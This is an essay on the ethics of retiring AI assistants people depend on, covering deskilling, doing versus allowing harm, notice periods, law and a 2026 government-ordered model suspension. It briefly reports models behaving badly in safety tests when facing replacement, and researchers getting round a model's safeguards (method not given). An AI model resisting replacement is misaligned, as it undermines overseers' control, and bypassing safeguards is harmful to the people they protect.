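Ardoline and Lenzo argue that companies damage users' thinking by letting their platforms get worse. They consider the objection that users are still better off than they were before the platform existed. On this view, a worsened service that is still worth using must be doing people some good, even if it helps them less than it did at its best.

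Ardoline and Lenzo reply that using a service changes people. They hand a task to the service because it does the task better, then they stop practising and their own skill declines. Someone who always searches the web remembers fewer facts but gets better at remembering how to find them. If the search engine then gets worse, she has trouble finding the facts she no longer remembers. She must either relearn the old skill or depend on some tool, which may well be the same search engine if it has no serious competitor.

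The scores for Ines show when this reply works. If her assistant gets worse and she scores only 70 with it, she is still ten points above where she began, even though her unaided skill has fallen. If she scores 55 with it, she is worse off than before she signed up, but she still has reason to use it because she would score only 50 without it. So the objection is wrong to infer from people's continued use of a service that it has left them better off. They compare it with what they can do without it now, which may be less than they could do before.

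Between 60 and 90, however, the objection stands. Ardoline and Lenzo accept something close to this, since they say users end up worse off than when they started once a platform reaches "a certain point of decay". They also accept that losing a skill can be a fair exchange. Someone who writes equations down may get worse at mental arithmetic but can do much harder mathematics.

Their reply suits complete withdrawal better than gradual decline. A poor service still gives some help to offset the lost skill, but a closed one gives none. If Ines gets no replacement, she falls straight to 50. But this assumes that she has lost skill, and the evidence for lasting deskilling is thin. Ardoline and Lenzo cite a study in which people who used satellite navigation learned less about their surroundings than people who used paper maps. This shows that they missed some learning, but not that anyone became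 worse at finding their way.

Even where skill has declined, the withdrawal didn't cause the decline. Ines's unaided score fell from 60 to 50 during the year she was using the assistant and doing excellent work. If the company had kept the service running, her score would have been just as low, and another year of use might have lowered it further. A complaint about those ten points should concern how the company designed and promoted the assistant, or how Ines chose to use it.

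### Does the provider do harm, or stop helping?

Even if the withdrawal did leave Ines worse off in whatever sense matters, many people would judge the provider more leniently if it had only stopped helping her. Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, gives an example in which you are driving two badly injured men to hospital and see a third, Charlie, trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. If you stop to free him, the two men will die, so it seems permissible to drive on. But if the boulder were blocking the road, it would not seem permissible to push it onto Charlie to get past. Charlie dies and the other two live in both versions, but in the second you kill him rather than let him die.

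Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by how a person is related to the sequence of events that leads to the harm. A person does harm by starting the sequence, or by keeping it going when it would have stopped, and allows harm by failing to stop the sequence or by removing an obstacle that was holding it back. When Teresa misses an appointment, the sequence begins with her being busy and forgetting things, and the assistant was the obstacle. On Foot's account, the provider therefore allowed the harm, even though somebody had to press a button to switch the assistant off. Warren Quinn thought the distinction depends on whether a person's most direct contribution to the harm is an action. By that standard, pressing the button seems to count as doing harm.

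McMahan, in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, looks closely at removals of this kind. In one of his cases, a firefighter puts a free-standing net under a burning building just as someone jumps. If the jumper's enemy snatches the net away, he kills the jumper. If the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, McMahan thinks he merely allows the jumper to die. Three things matter on his account:

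- whether the person who removes the aid is the one who provided it
- whether the aid would continue without anything more from the provider
- whether it has started to work

Removing aid counts as allowing harm only if the remover provided it and it either needs more from the provider or hasn't yet started to work. A model on a company's servers needs electricity, computers and staff every day, so retiring it counts as allowing harm. But if Teresa has bought a program that runs entirely on her laptop, and the company disables it over the internet, the company seems to be doing harm, because the program would have kept working without the company's help.

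Woollard puts more weight on who the obstacle belongs to. If you take away your own net to save your wife, you decline to let a stranger use it, but if you take the stranger's net, you harm him. This distinction gives a plausible result when applied to each part of an assistant. The model belongs to the company. The notes are harder to classify, since the company stores them but Teresa wrote them. If they are hers, the company harms her by deleting them, even if it could have retired the model without harming her.

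Persson and Savulescu argue in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005) that this kind of reasoning is circular. McMahan counts aid as needing more from its provider when it uses resources that properly belong to them. But resources properly belong to someone when they may rightfully use them, so we have to decide that removing the aid is permissible before we can call it allowing a death. In their view, someone who switches off a life-support machine causes the death no matter who owns the machine. They don't conclude that switching it off is wrong. They think it absurd to forbid someone to withdraw aid they were free not to give in the first place, and they deny that the difference between killing and letting die matters morally.

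Their criticism is fair if we want a purely factual distinction, but it matters less in a dispute about a company's servers, because both sides already agree who owns them. Still, ownership doesn't excuse every withdrawal. In one of Woollard's variations, a man takes away his own net because the heat might damage its expensive frame, and many people would call that murder. Even if retiring a model only allows harm, a company that does it to save a little money may have a poor excuse.

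Stopping can also be a way of doing harm when others have arranged things around you. Foot remarked that an actor who fails to turn up for a performance usually spoils it, rather than allowing it to be spoiled. *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* (2008) suggests that we can see him as starting a very short sequence that ends in a spoiled evening. A company that sells a year's subscription and stops the service after a month resembles the actor, while a company that ends a free service it offered from month to month resembles a musician who stops playing in the park on Sundays.

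### What the user gave up

Quinn imagines a man who usually fires up his aged neighbour's furnace before the fuel runs out. One day the man rushes off to save some friends, and the neighbour dies of cold. The man allows the death but doesn't kill him. Now suppose that, after years of this help, the neighbour had sold his electric heater because the man had told him he would never need it again. The man still only stays away, but the neighbour has a stronger complaint.

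This kind of reliance isn't among McMahan's three factors. It seems to matter because it changes what the person has left when the help ends. Ines might have thrown away her paper diary, let an experienced secretary go, or stopped practising. If the company encouraged her to do these things, it can't fairly say it has only returned her to where she was. If it warned her to keep a diary and she didn't, more of the responsibility is hers.

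Frances Kamm argues that someone who is allowed to die loses only what he would have had through the help, at that time, of the person who lets him die. This fits Ines's loss of the 30 points between 60 and 90, which she had only while the company helped her, but not her loss of the ten points between 50 and 60, which she had before she used the assistant.

Those ten points resemble a case that Persson and Savulescu call Shock. A machine supplies a dying patient with a drug, and his body adapts to it so thoroughly that he will die of shock if the supply stops. They say that someone who switches off the machine kills him, because the withdrawal creates a new cause of death besides the disease. Likewise, a user who has adapted to an assistant may do worse without it than if she had never had one. The comparison is imperfect because the patient's shock begins only at withdrawal, whereas Ines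 had already lost her skill by then. Her confusion on the first morning, when she tries a routine that no longer works, is closer to Shock.

McMahan's original rule for withdrawing aid also required that the provider not be responsible for the person's need. According to Persson and Savulescu, he later held that a provider who caused the need and then disconnects the person still only lets them die, but also lets the act that caused the need become a killing.

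The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who, in the morning, poisons a teapot from which another person drinks every afternoon. If she keeps quiet at lunchtime, she isn't poisoning anyone then, but she is allowing her earlier act to become a killing. Most of us think she must warn the victim, even if she could use the time to save five strangers from drowning. The encyclopedia reports an argument that such cases fall between doing harm and merely allowing it. A provider whose product weakened its users' skills would be in a milder version of this position when it withdrew the product. It would have more reason to care about the ten points its users had lost than about the 30 that the product had temporarily added. Unlike the poisoner, it gave its users something useful, and they chose to take it.

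### Implants that lose their makers' support

Companies have also withdrawn support from devices inside people's heads. Rita Leggett, the patient R whose case Cassinadri and Ienca analysed, had an implant that warned her of epileptic seizures and lost it against her wishes. Second Sight, which made retinal implants for blind people, stopped supporting the implants while people still had them in their eyes.

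These cases count heavily against the view that returning someone to the state she started from cannot harm her. Leggett had seizures without warning before she received the implant, and she had them without warning again after losing it. A blind person whose retinal implant fails is blind again. If the provider's argument about Teresa were right, neither would have been harmed as long as the operations left no lasting damage. Few people would accept that, and learning that the company had lent the device for free would not change their minds.

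In *Neuro-ProsthEthics*, Heinrichs, Beck and Friedrich nevertheless draw a sharp line between implants and other tools. They observe that makers often stop supporting external tools for thinking, and that this raises no serious moral issue. Abandoning implants does raise one, they say, and has started a debate about producers' long-term duties and the precautions health services should take.

Part of this difference is real. If a company abandons an implant, the patient may have to choose between surgery to remove it and living with a useless object in her body. She can't quickly replace it, whereas most people who lose an AI assistant can find some kind of substitute within an hour. An implant that warns of seizures or restores a little sight may also matter more to a person than an assistant that helps with letters.

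But these differences concern how much someone loses and how hard it is to recover, and losing an external tool can also mean a large loss and a difficult recovery. Samir, who can't remember his appointments without his reminder app, might be more helpless after losing it than some people would be after losing an implant. Heinrichs and colleagues contrast a personalised smartphone with the same phone on its factory settings, and note that people value the personalised one more. It is hard to see why losing that personalisation should raise no serious issue merely because the phone is outside the body.

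The assistant's user is more exposed in one respect, because a hosted assistant stops as soon as the company turns it off, while an implant may go on working after its maker stops supporting it, until a part fails or the battery runs down. On McMahan's account, taking out a working implant looks like doing harm because the implant needs little from its maker, while switching off the assistant looks like ceasing to help. So the more dependent a company keeps its users on its own servers, the easier it becomes to describe a withdrawal as merely the end of its help, which is a reason not to let that description decide how seriously we take the loss.

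### When removal helps the user

The discussion so far has covered only assistants that were good for the people who lost them. The philosopher Jesper Aagaard complains that researchers on extended minds nearly always assume that a technology is good for its user, which he calls the "dogma of harmony". Ardoline and Lenzo report two of his counterexamples, bad habits and the loss of skills, both of which can develop without anyone intending them.

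Hostile scaffolding is a narrower category, in which a tool serves somebody else at the user's expense. Timms and Spurrett note that designers have used techniques that keep people gambling in casinos to keep them scrolling in apps. They think such tools are common where one party has much control over the surroundings, as the provider of an assistant does.

An assistant is hostile if it sends Ines to more expensive suppliers because they pay the company, but not if it weakens her planning only because she stops practising. With the hostile assistant, she might still score 90 for speed and tidiness while losing money on every order. If the company withdrew it, she would plan more slowly but buy more sensibly. On the counterfactual account, the withdrawal could benefit her overall, though it would still harm her in one respect.

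Ardoline and Lenzo also cite Jelle Bruineberg and Regina Fabry's argument that people who let their minds wander by scrolling on a phone suffer the usual drawbacks of distraction but miss the benefits of ordinary daydreaming, such as greater creativity. Someone who lost an app they used this way might be bored on the bus at first, but later have more ideas there.

Whether removal helps also depends on the alternative. Ines may be better off with no assistant than with a hostile one, but much worse off than with one that no longer takes payments from suppliers. Ardoline and Lenzo make a similar point about the advice to simply give up on platforms that have got worse. That would mean giving up real goods too, they say, and Google's search engine was good for its users before it declined. If a company could cheaply repair an assistant, showing that the assistant had been bad for users doesn't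 show that closing it was best for them.

Even a justified removal may leave people needing help. Shiffrin argues that a surgeon who rightly amputates a leg to save a patient's life has still inflicted a harm, and that the patient's condition gives others strong reasons to provide pain relief and an artificial leg. If Ines's hostile assistant was also the only place where she kept her appointments, she is better off without it, but she will soon need another place to keep them.

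## What do providers owe people who rely on an assistant?

A provider may be entitled to close an assistant and still owe its users notice and a copy of their data, just as a landlord entitled to end a tenancy still can't lock the tenant out with their furniture inside. Teresa learned of the closure only on the morning it happened. With a month's warning and a copy of her bookings, she would have made her noon appointment and still had her customers' addresses.

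Few of the duties a provider might have depend on whether a user's mind extended into the assistant. But the duties rest on different premises, some easier to accept than others.

### What each duty depends on

The duty to warn people before they rely on an assistant needs only the premise that a company shouldn't let customers arrange their lives around a false impression it could easily correct. A useful warning would tell Teresa how long the company expects to run the model and whether she can take her notes with her. The warning has to come early, because after two years without a diary she could do little with it. A company that advertises an assistant as the end of forgetting, and mentions closure only in its terms, gives the same kind of false assurance as the man who told his neighbour he would never need his heater again.

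If a company should spare people a serious loss when it can do so at little cost, it should give notice before retiring a model. Announcing a date costs almost nothing, but giving people time to move costs more because the company has to keep the old model running while they try the new one. Wu describes research on software interfaces that recommends warning developers first, naming a replacement, and removing the old interface only later. People who chat with a model may need more time than that research suggests, since habits they formed with one model may not carry over to another that does the same job.

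The case for letting users export their notes is stronger because the notes are plausibly theirs. If they are, deleting them is more than a refusal to keep helping. Even someone who doubts that Teresa owns her notes should accept that copying them costs the company little and could save her weeks of phone calls. Export also gives users some bargaining power. Wu cites Engels's argument that people who can't move their data are less able to negotiate when a service changes its prices or terms.

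The claim that providers owe users access to older versions needs a stronger premise, such as that the model's way of working was part of the user's mind, that the company promised to keep the model available, or that no successor does the job for her. If Teresa can draft letters just as well after two weeks with the new model, it is hard to see why the company should run the old one for her sake.

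Providers may also have a duty to design assistants so that people keep their own skills. If an assistant's design contributed to a loss of skill like Ines's, the company shares responsibility for it. The hint-giving chatbot in the Turkish school suggests that design can make a difference. But Teresa pays for finished letters, and an assistant that gave her hints instead would be maddening. It seems fairer to require companies to offer a way to practise and to tell people which skills they may lose than to make every user work harder.

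OpenAI has adopted a related aim. In October 2025, it added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to the document that sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the section discourages language that could make users isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant.

### People who depend on an assistant for basic functioning

A company owes all its users, even someone who only asks about films, an honest warning, notice and a copy of their data. Samir needs more than that. He may forget a notice as easily as he forgets an appointment, so the company should repeat it and send it to his daughter as well. He also needs the old and new apps to run side by side for a while, and someone to check that he is using the new one before the old one stops.

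The company has these extra duties because he lacks alternatives and because it helped create his reliance. A firm that sells a reminder app to people with memory problems has invited them to depend on it. A firm whose general chatbot turns out to be good at reminders has done so to a lesser degree. But once it knows that some people can't manage without the chatbot, it can't reasonably treat them like its other users.

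Clowes and colleagues point out that a company may have to pry into people's files to discover who depends on them. British electricity companies avoid a similar problem by keeping a register that customers can join if, for example, they use medical equipment at home. The companies warn these customers about planned power cuts. An AI provider could keep a register like this, which users or their carers could choose to join. Some people would exaggerate their need, but extra warnings cost so little that this would hardly matter.

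### How much notice companies give

OpenAI and Anthropic offer their models through chat apps and through programming interfaces, which developers use to build the models into their own software. Developers usually get more notice than people who use the chat apps when a model is being removed.

OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice for its generally available models and three months for specialised variants. It may give as little as two weeks for preview models, and can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and every notice it has given since December 2025 has been 60 to 62 days long.

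Anthropic's schedule applies to its developer platforms and doesn't list the chat app. Hong reports in *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was due to leave the app's model menu on 15 May 2026, but developers could use it until 30 November.

People who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT got 15 days' notice before its retirement in February 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had improved the personality of its newer models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Low use is a good reason to retire a model, but it doesn't affect how long the remaining users need to switch.

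Organisations had longer to switch. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could use GPT-4o in custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task) until 3 April. VentureBeat reported that developers had about three months to stop using one version of the model.

One reason to treat developers differently is that their software may stop working altogether when a model disappears, whereas someone using ChatGPT gets an answer from a newer model. OpenAI also kept people's conversations and continued them with its newer models, so users didn't lose their records. Still, a company with its own technical staff can usually cope better with a quick change than Samir can.

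Later notices for ChatGPT users varied from one month to three.

| Model | Who was using it | Notice | Withdrawal date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT users | 15 days | 13 February 2026 |
| GPT-4.5 | ChatGPT users | 30 days | 27 June 2026 |
| o3 | ChatGPT users | 90 days | 26 August 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 | ChatGPT users | About a month | 23 December 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Developers | 61 days | 30 November 2026 |
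| GPT-5 | Developers | 6 months | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o | Developers | 3 months | 14 January 2027 |

OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o, half of what it promises for generally available models, and its schedule doesn't include a reason for the difference. The shutdown will also remove the fixed older versions that some of GPT-4o's admirers could still use through the API.

The retirement of GPT-5.6 shows how hard it can be for users to plan ahead. In mid-November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* stated that "The GPT-6 rollout does not retire older selectable models." By 24 November the company had set a retirement date for GPT-5.6, which Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026) gives as 23 December. Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) quoted users who found the news "painful". OpenAI's earlier statement was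 literally true, because the retirement came with GPT-6.2 rather than GPT-6. But anyone deciding whether to build a routine around GPT-5.6 could easily have taken it to mean that the model would remain available for a while.

Anthropic's schedule gives people more warning before they come to rely on a model. It lists a tentative earliest retirement date for each active model. For Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, that date is 9 November 2027. Teresa would find this useful if the app showed it to her, but she is unlikely to look for it in a manual for programmers.

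### What Anthropic preserves, and for whom

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) lists four drawbacks of retiring models. Some users value a particular model, researchers lose the chance to study it, and the model might have interests of its own. Some models also behaved badly in safety tests when they faced replacement.

Anthropic's main promise was to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. A model could then be studied or brought back later, but users can't do anything with weights stored on a company's computers. Anthropic also promised to interview each model about its development and use, and to record any preferences it has about future models. These interviews are mainly for safety and for the model's own sake. For users, Anthropic published a trial version of a support page with advice on moving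 to another model, after its interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6 included a request for such help.

Anthropic did more for users when it retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. Paying subscribers can still choose the model in the chat app, and developers can apply to use it. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company kept this model available partly because many users loved it and partly because it was interesting to study. Anthropic also gave Opus 3 a newsletter for its essays after the model expressed a wish to share its reflections. Of these measures, only continued access helps a person who relied on Opus 3 to plan her week.

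Anthropic made no such promise about its other models. It hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, but users can't plan their work around that.

### What the law requires

The law mostly treats the loss of a digital service as a matter of contracts and data. The main laws on digital services and companion chatbots don't treat withdrawing a service as a personal injury to the user.

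A 2019 European Union directive on digital content and services protects consumers when a company changes a service they use over a period of time. If a change goes beyond what is needed to keep the service working as agreed, the company must have a valid reason that the contract provides for, explain the change clearly and not charge for it. If the change makes the service more than slightly worse for a consumer, she can usually end the contract within 30 days, unless the company lets her keep the unchanged version at no extra cost. This gives companies some reason to preserve older versions, but they can let people leave instead. The right to end the contract doesn't help Gwen, because she could have left anyway and leaving wouldn't help her sleep.

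A consumer who ends a contract under these rules can generally ask for the material she created. EU data protection law separately lets people obtain personal data they gave a company, in a format another service can read. Teresa wouldn't count as a consumer under the directive because she used the assistant for her business, but the data protection rule could still help her recover what she typed in about herself. It might not cover the costings the assistant worked out.

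Another EU directive, on defective products, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. Its definition of personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". The directive also covers destroyed data, unless the data is used for professional purposes. If a faulty update wiped Samir's appointments, he might therefore have a claim for lost data, while Teresa wouldn't have one for her bookings. A planned closure doesn't by itself make a product defective.

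California and New York both passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. Both laws cover reminders to users that they are talking to an AI and require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's law adds protections for children and lets people sue if a violation injures them. As passed, neither law sets a notice period for closing a companion service.

Bye and Kuhlmann object that these laws treat close relationships with AI as unhealthy by default. That objection doesn't seem to fit the rules about suicide, which would make sense for any chatbot that people confide in. But lawmakers seem to have thought more about how people become attached than about what happens to them when a company ends the relationship.

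China's new rules on companion services have had the most dramatic effect. Five government bodies issued them on 10 April 2026, three months before they came into force. According to a law firm's translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), they cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Sixth Tone reports that workplace assistants and customer-service bots aren't affected. The rules don't forbid companions altogether. They require safety assessments and measures against addiction, with extra protection for children and elderly people, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

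The largest platforms removed their companion features anyway. The Next Web (2026) reports that on 3 July, Doubao told users that its customised agents would go offline on 15 July, but that users could view their data until 15 October. Qwen announced a day later that it would disable its humanlike agents on 10 July, and that users would lose their settings and past conversations. Doubao cited "product function adjustments". Quartz (2026) attributes both removals to the new rules.

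Someone who talked to a Qwen companion every night therefore had six days to find another way to calm down. The companies had known the final rules since April and could have warned people much sooner. According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, the government's December 2025 draft required companies to handle shutdowns transparently and responsibly. A fixed minimum notice period would have protected users better than that general instruction, because without one, a law against emotional dependence can do the most harm to people who are already dependent.

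### Does accepting the terms amount to consent?

Suppose the terms Teresa accepted let the company withdraw the assistant at any time. They may give it a legal right to do so, but when she accepted them, the assistant held none of her bookings and she had nothing to lose. Two years later, the same terms covered the loss of her only record of where she was due. We wouldn't say she had agreed to that loss, just as we wouldn't say a patient had agreed to a major operation because she once signed a form for a minor one that also mentioned "any other procedure".

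Consent also requires a reasonable chance to refuse. If every provider has similar terms, Teresa could refuse only by doing without an assistant, which may be hard if her competitors all use one. Samir's daughter probably accepted the terms for him, and he may not know they exist.

European law covers part of this problem. A 1993 directive on unfair contracts lists terms that may be unfair to consumers, including one that lets a company end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice even when it has no serious grounds for doing so. A consumer who accepted such a term may therefore not be bound by it.

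The informed-consent rule that Vold and Hernández-Orallo propose would go further by giving every user a veto. Among a million users, someone would always refuse, so the company could never retire a model. A more reasonable rule would let the company retire the model without users' consent but would not let it use the old terms as an excuse for skipping notice or deleting users' records.

### Ownership and a right to continued service

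Stronge argues that technologies which store our memories or help us use language should not be in private hands, because people shouldn't have to depend on companies' terms for something so important. He compares these technologies to water and electricity utilities, which many cities own. He proposes cooperatives, open standards and a public AI agency modelled on a health service. He also wants free or subsidised access for everyone, because otherwise society could divide into people with good cognitive tools and people without them.

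Stronge bases these proposals on the extended mind, but his comparison with water suggests that the proposals don't depend on that idea. People support public ownership of water because they can't live without it and usually have only one supplier, not because they think it is part of them. They could make a similar argument about an assistant even if it were only an aid and not part of the user's mind.

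Public ownership wouldn't guarantee that a service continued, either, since governments sometimes close public services such as libraries. And if assistants are parts of their users' minds, a government that ran them would control part of each user's mind, which many people would find more alarming than a company doing so.

Stronge's other suggestion deals with withdrawal more directly. He borrows Lazar's idea of AI agents that run on users' own computers, entirely under the users' control. A company couldn't end such an assistant by switching off its servers. Teresa would have to maintain it herself or pay someone to, and it might be less capable than the assistants that large companies run. She might still prefer it for her bookings, where being able to keep the assistant may matter more than how capable it is.

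Some people want rights against the companies instead. According to Wu, Luo and Chen Ying Claude treat the discontinuation of a model as "dispossession" and argue that existing law doesn't deal with it adequately. A right to keep using a model would prevent the loss, but it would be expensive. Anthropic reports that its costs rise roughly in line with the number of models it offers. Its schedule lists 18 models still available to developers and 20 retired since 2024. If it had kept them all, it would be running about twice as many, and it would have to raise prices or take money and computing power from work on better models.

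The right could also discourage companies from making the products that people need most. A start-up planning a reminder app for people with dementia would know that some customers might depend on it for the rest of their lives. If the start-up had to keep the app running that long, it might decide not to make one, and Samir would never have had the app.

A narrower duty could protect him without this drawback. The company would owe dependent users a working substitute and help with the move, but not permanent access to the original product. OpenAI already tells developers that they may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, so customers who can pay may be able to keep access. The start-up could make a cheaper arrangement before it sold its first subscription. It could get a hospital or charity to agree to take over the app if the business failed, and set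 aside enough of each customer's fee to run the old service for three months while families moved the appointments across.

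## Should users' reliance count against shutting a system down?

A charity can keep a failed company's app running for its users, but that doesn't help when the app itself is dangerous. Suppose criminals discover that the model behind Samir's reminder app can help them break into hospital computers, and the developer can't quickly fix this. The model puts patients at risk every day it stays on, but if the developer switches it off, Samir and thousands of people like him will miss appointments and doses of medicine.

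*ChatGPT is creepily smart, weirdly chummy*, a January 2023 column in The Irish Times, considers this kind of conflict. It says that if minds extend into AI, then in a few decades using a kill switch will seem like "conducting a lobotomy on whole populations", and that an AI wouldn't need to defend itself because its users would do it.

### Peters's argument about bias

The philosopher Uwe Peters found a similar problem in debates about prejudice. Implicit biases are largely unconscious or automatic associations, such as linking women with childcare. People pick them up from films, workplaces and conversation, and then reinforce the same customs by acting on them. Peters (2022), in *Extended Implicit Bias*, argues that this two-way influence meets common conditions for extended cognition. If we accept those conditions, a manager's bias may lie partly in the customs of the office. But then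 reforming the office would mean altering the manager's mind. Peters sets out the difficulty as an argument:

1. By widely accepted moral and legal standards, intentionally dismantling a part of a person that is responsible for her faculties is generally assault if she doesn't consent.
2. If someone's bias extends into unjust social structures, those structures are parts of that person responsible for mental faculties.
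3. So, if bias does extend, dismantling the structures without that person's consent is generally assault.
4. But dismantling them through ordinary policies, such as hiding applicants' names on CVs, isn't generally assault.
5. So bias doesn't extend into unjust social structures.

Peters takes the first premise from Carter and Palermos but adds "generally" to allow for exceptions. Peters concludes that supporters of extended cognition face a conflict, because their own conditions suggest that bias extends and there are strong moral reasons to deny that it does. Peters doesn't claim to have refuted extended cognition.

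We can make the same argument about AI by replacing the office customs with the model behind Samir's app. If the model is part of its users' minds, then shutting it down without their consent is generally assault. Closing a dangerous service isn't an assault on its customers, so the model isn't part of their minds.

Someone who believes in extended minds can avoid this conclusion by rejecting the first premise, which was already too broad because it left out force. Another reason to reject it doesn't depend on software. Suppose Inga has an implant deep in her brain that does some of her remembering, and it develops a fault that stops other people's pacemakers. If there were no other way to protect them, most of us would let a court order doctors to switch it off, even though it was as much a part of her mind as anything could be. So being part of a mind doesn't give a thing absolute protection,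 whether it is inside the head or on a server. Peters's argument therefore counts against absolute protection for extended minds, but not against the claim that minds extend.

It also gives us a reason not to base protection on how closely a person and a system are coupled. Peters points out that powerful people have more influence over social structures than the people those structures harm. On the feedback test, a bigot who runs a television channel would therefore have a better claim than his victims that the structures are part of his mind. Similarly, a fraudster who has spent a year refining his scams with a model may be in a much tighter loop with it than Samir, who only receives reminders, but it would be absurd to give the fraudster the stronger claim to keep the model.

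Shared systems create another problem. Peters considers someone who relies on Wikipedia so heavily that it becomes part of her mind. Peters argues that others wouldn't be free to edit it just because she doesn't own it, since the rules against assault protect persons and don't require people to own their parts. If Peters is right, two users of one model could have incompatible rights. The developer couldn't respect a veto from both if one needed a misleading flaw removed and the other had adapted her work to the model as it was.

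### A right, a cost or a claim to help

Some people might still defend a right against removal. Peters quotes the philosopher Warren Quinn, who held that people should have the primary say over their own bodies and minds, even if this doesn't make everyone better off, because denying them a say would be "a grave indignity". English law similarly lets a competent adult refuse medical treatment for a bizarre reason or none, even if she will certainly die without it. A right this strong would protect users from a government that exaggerated a danger to punish a company it disliked.

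But a patient who refuses treatment usually risks only her own life, while users who kept a dangerous model running would be risking other people's. Even the right to refuse treatment may have limits when others are in danger. Peters cites Douglas and colleagues, who wrote about compulsory treatment in a pandemic. They hold that a state can interfere with people's bodily integrity if the interference is lawful, proportionate and has a legitimate aim. Samir would also be asking for more than the patient does, because he wants a company to keep supplying something, while she only wants doctors to leave her alone.

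We could instead treat users' reliance as a reason to keep a system running and weigh it against the danger. This works whether or not users' minds extend into the system, and it explains why a very small risk wouldn't justify cutting off millions of people. Regulators make similar judgments about medicines. A drug that damages a few patients' livers may stay on sale if other patients can't manage without it.

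Counting users' losses against a shutdown could give the most protection to the most irresponsible companies, because a product is harder to shut down when its users are helpless without it. Ignoring those losses would be unfair to users, who suffer just as much whoever is to blame. It would be better to count the losses and make the company pay for reducing them, so that it has less to gain from encouraging dependence.

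Another view is that users are owed notice and help but have no veto. We treat the tenants of a collapsing building this way. The council can order them out whether or not they agree, because the building is no safer with 200 tenants than with 20, but it should help them find somewhere to sleep and let them fetch their medicine. This is the fairest way to treat users once someone has rightly decided to shut a system down, but it doesn't tell us when to make that decision. If the building has only a small crack, the tenants' need for a home is a good reason to let them stay while builders repair it. Reliance should therefore count when we decide whether and how quickly to shut a system down, and users should still get help if the decision goes against them.

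### What could replace consent?

A surgeon may cut into a healthy part of a patient's brain to reach a tumour, even if this could damage her speech, but normally he must ask her first. If she is unconscious and will die without the operation, he can go ahead without asking, unless he had months to wake her up and ask.

Getting each user's consent is impossible when millions of people use a system. Peters contrasts individual consent with the collective consent that voters give when they elect a government. People are used to letting officials decide about public institutions, but Peters doubts that they would as readily let officials decide about parts of their own minds. Elections also exclude people in other countries, where many users of American AI systems live.

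In June 2026, the United States government showed how quickly a state can remove a model. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at once, so it disabled both models for everyone. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported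 on 1 July that access had returned worldwide.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify weaknesses in software. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the government's case as put by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said that the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. Anthropic thought the technique was narrow and the weaknesses minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several less capable models could find the same weaknesses. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little for safety, because attackers could have used those models instead. To justify shutting a system down, a government needs to show how much danger the shutdown would remove, which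 may be much less than the danger the system poses.

The order disrupted people's work. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration among customers who had been experimenting with the models for cybersecurity. CXM (2026) quoted a British MP, Alistair Carns, as saying that "a foreign government" switched off the most advanced model while British companies were testing it and hospitals were piloting it. In CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, Nadia Kadhim warned of far-reaching consequences for European and British hospitals, energy providers and banks.

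These reports describe interrupted trials and fears about the future, rather than people who could no longer do something they used to do. Fable 5 had been public for three days, too short a time for users to lose a skill or forget how they worked before. Anthropic's other models also kept running. The episode therefore provides little evidence about cognitive injury, but the same kind of order could one day remove a model that people had relied on for years.

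Several critics have proposed rules for such orders. The Atlantic Council recommends that the government publish its criteria, including a notice period and a way to appeal. Before suspending a widely used model, officials would have to make a written finding of broad, continuing harm and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls for court review and mandatory disclosure, and suggests that Congress might have the power to overrule a restriction. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but objects that the government acted after the launch and without agreed thresholds.

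Such rules are a reasonable substitute for asking every user, because officials would have to give their reasons to someone who could overrule them. But the rules would mainly protect developers. Neither the Atlantic Council nor the Center for American Progress asks officials to estimate how many people depend on a model or how those people would manage without it. An appeal could include someone who speaks for users like Samir, for whom even 30 days without reminders is a long time. The rules would also do little for people outside the United States. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that even allied governments lost access to a model important to their security.

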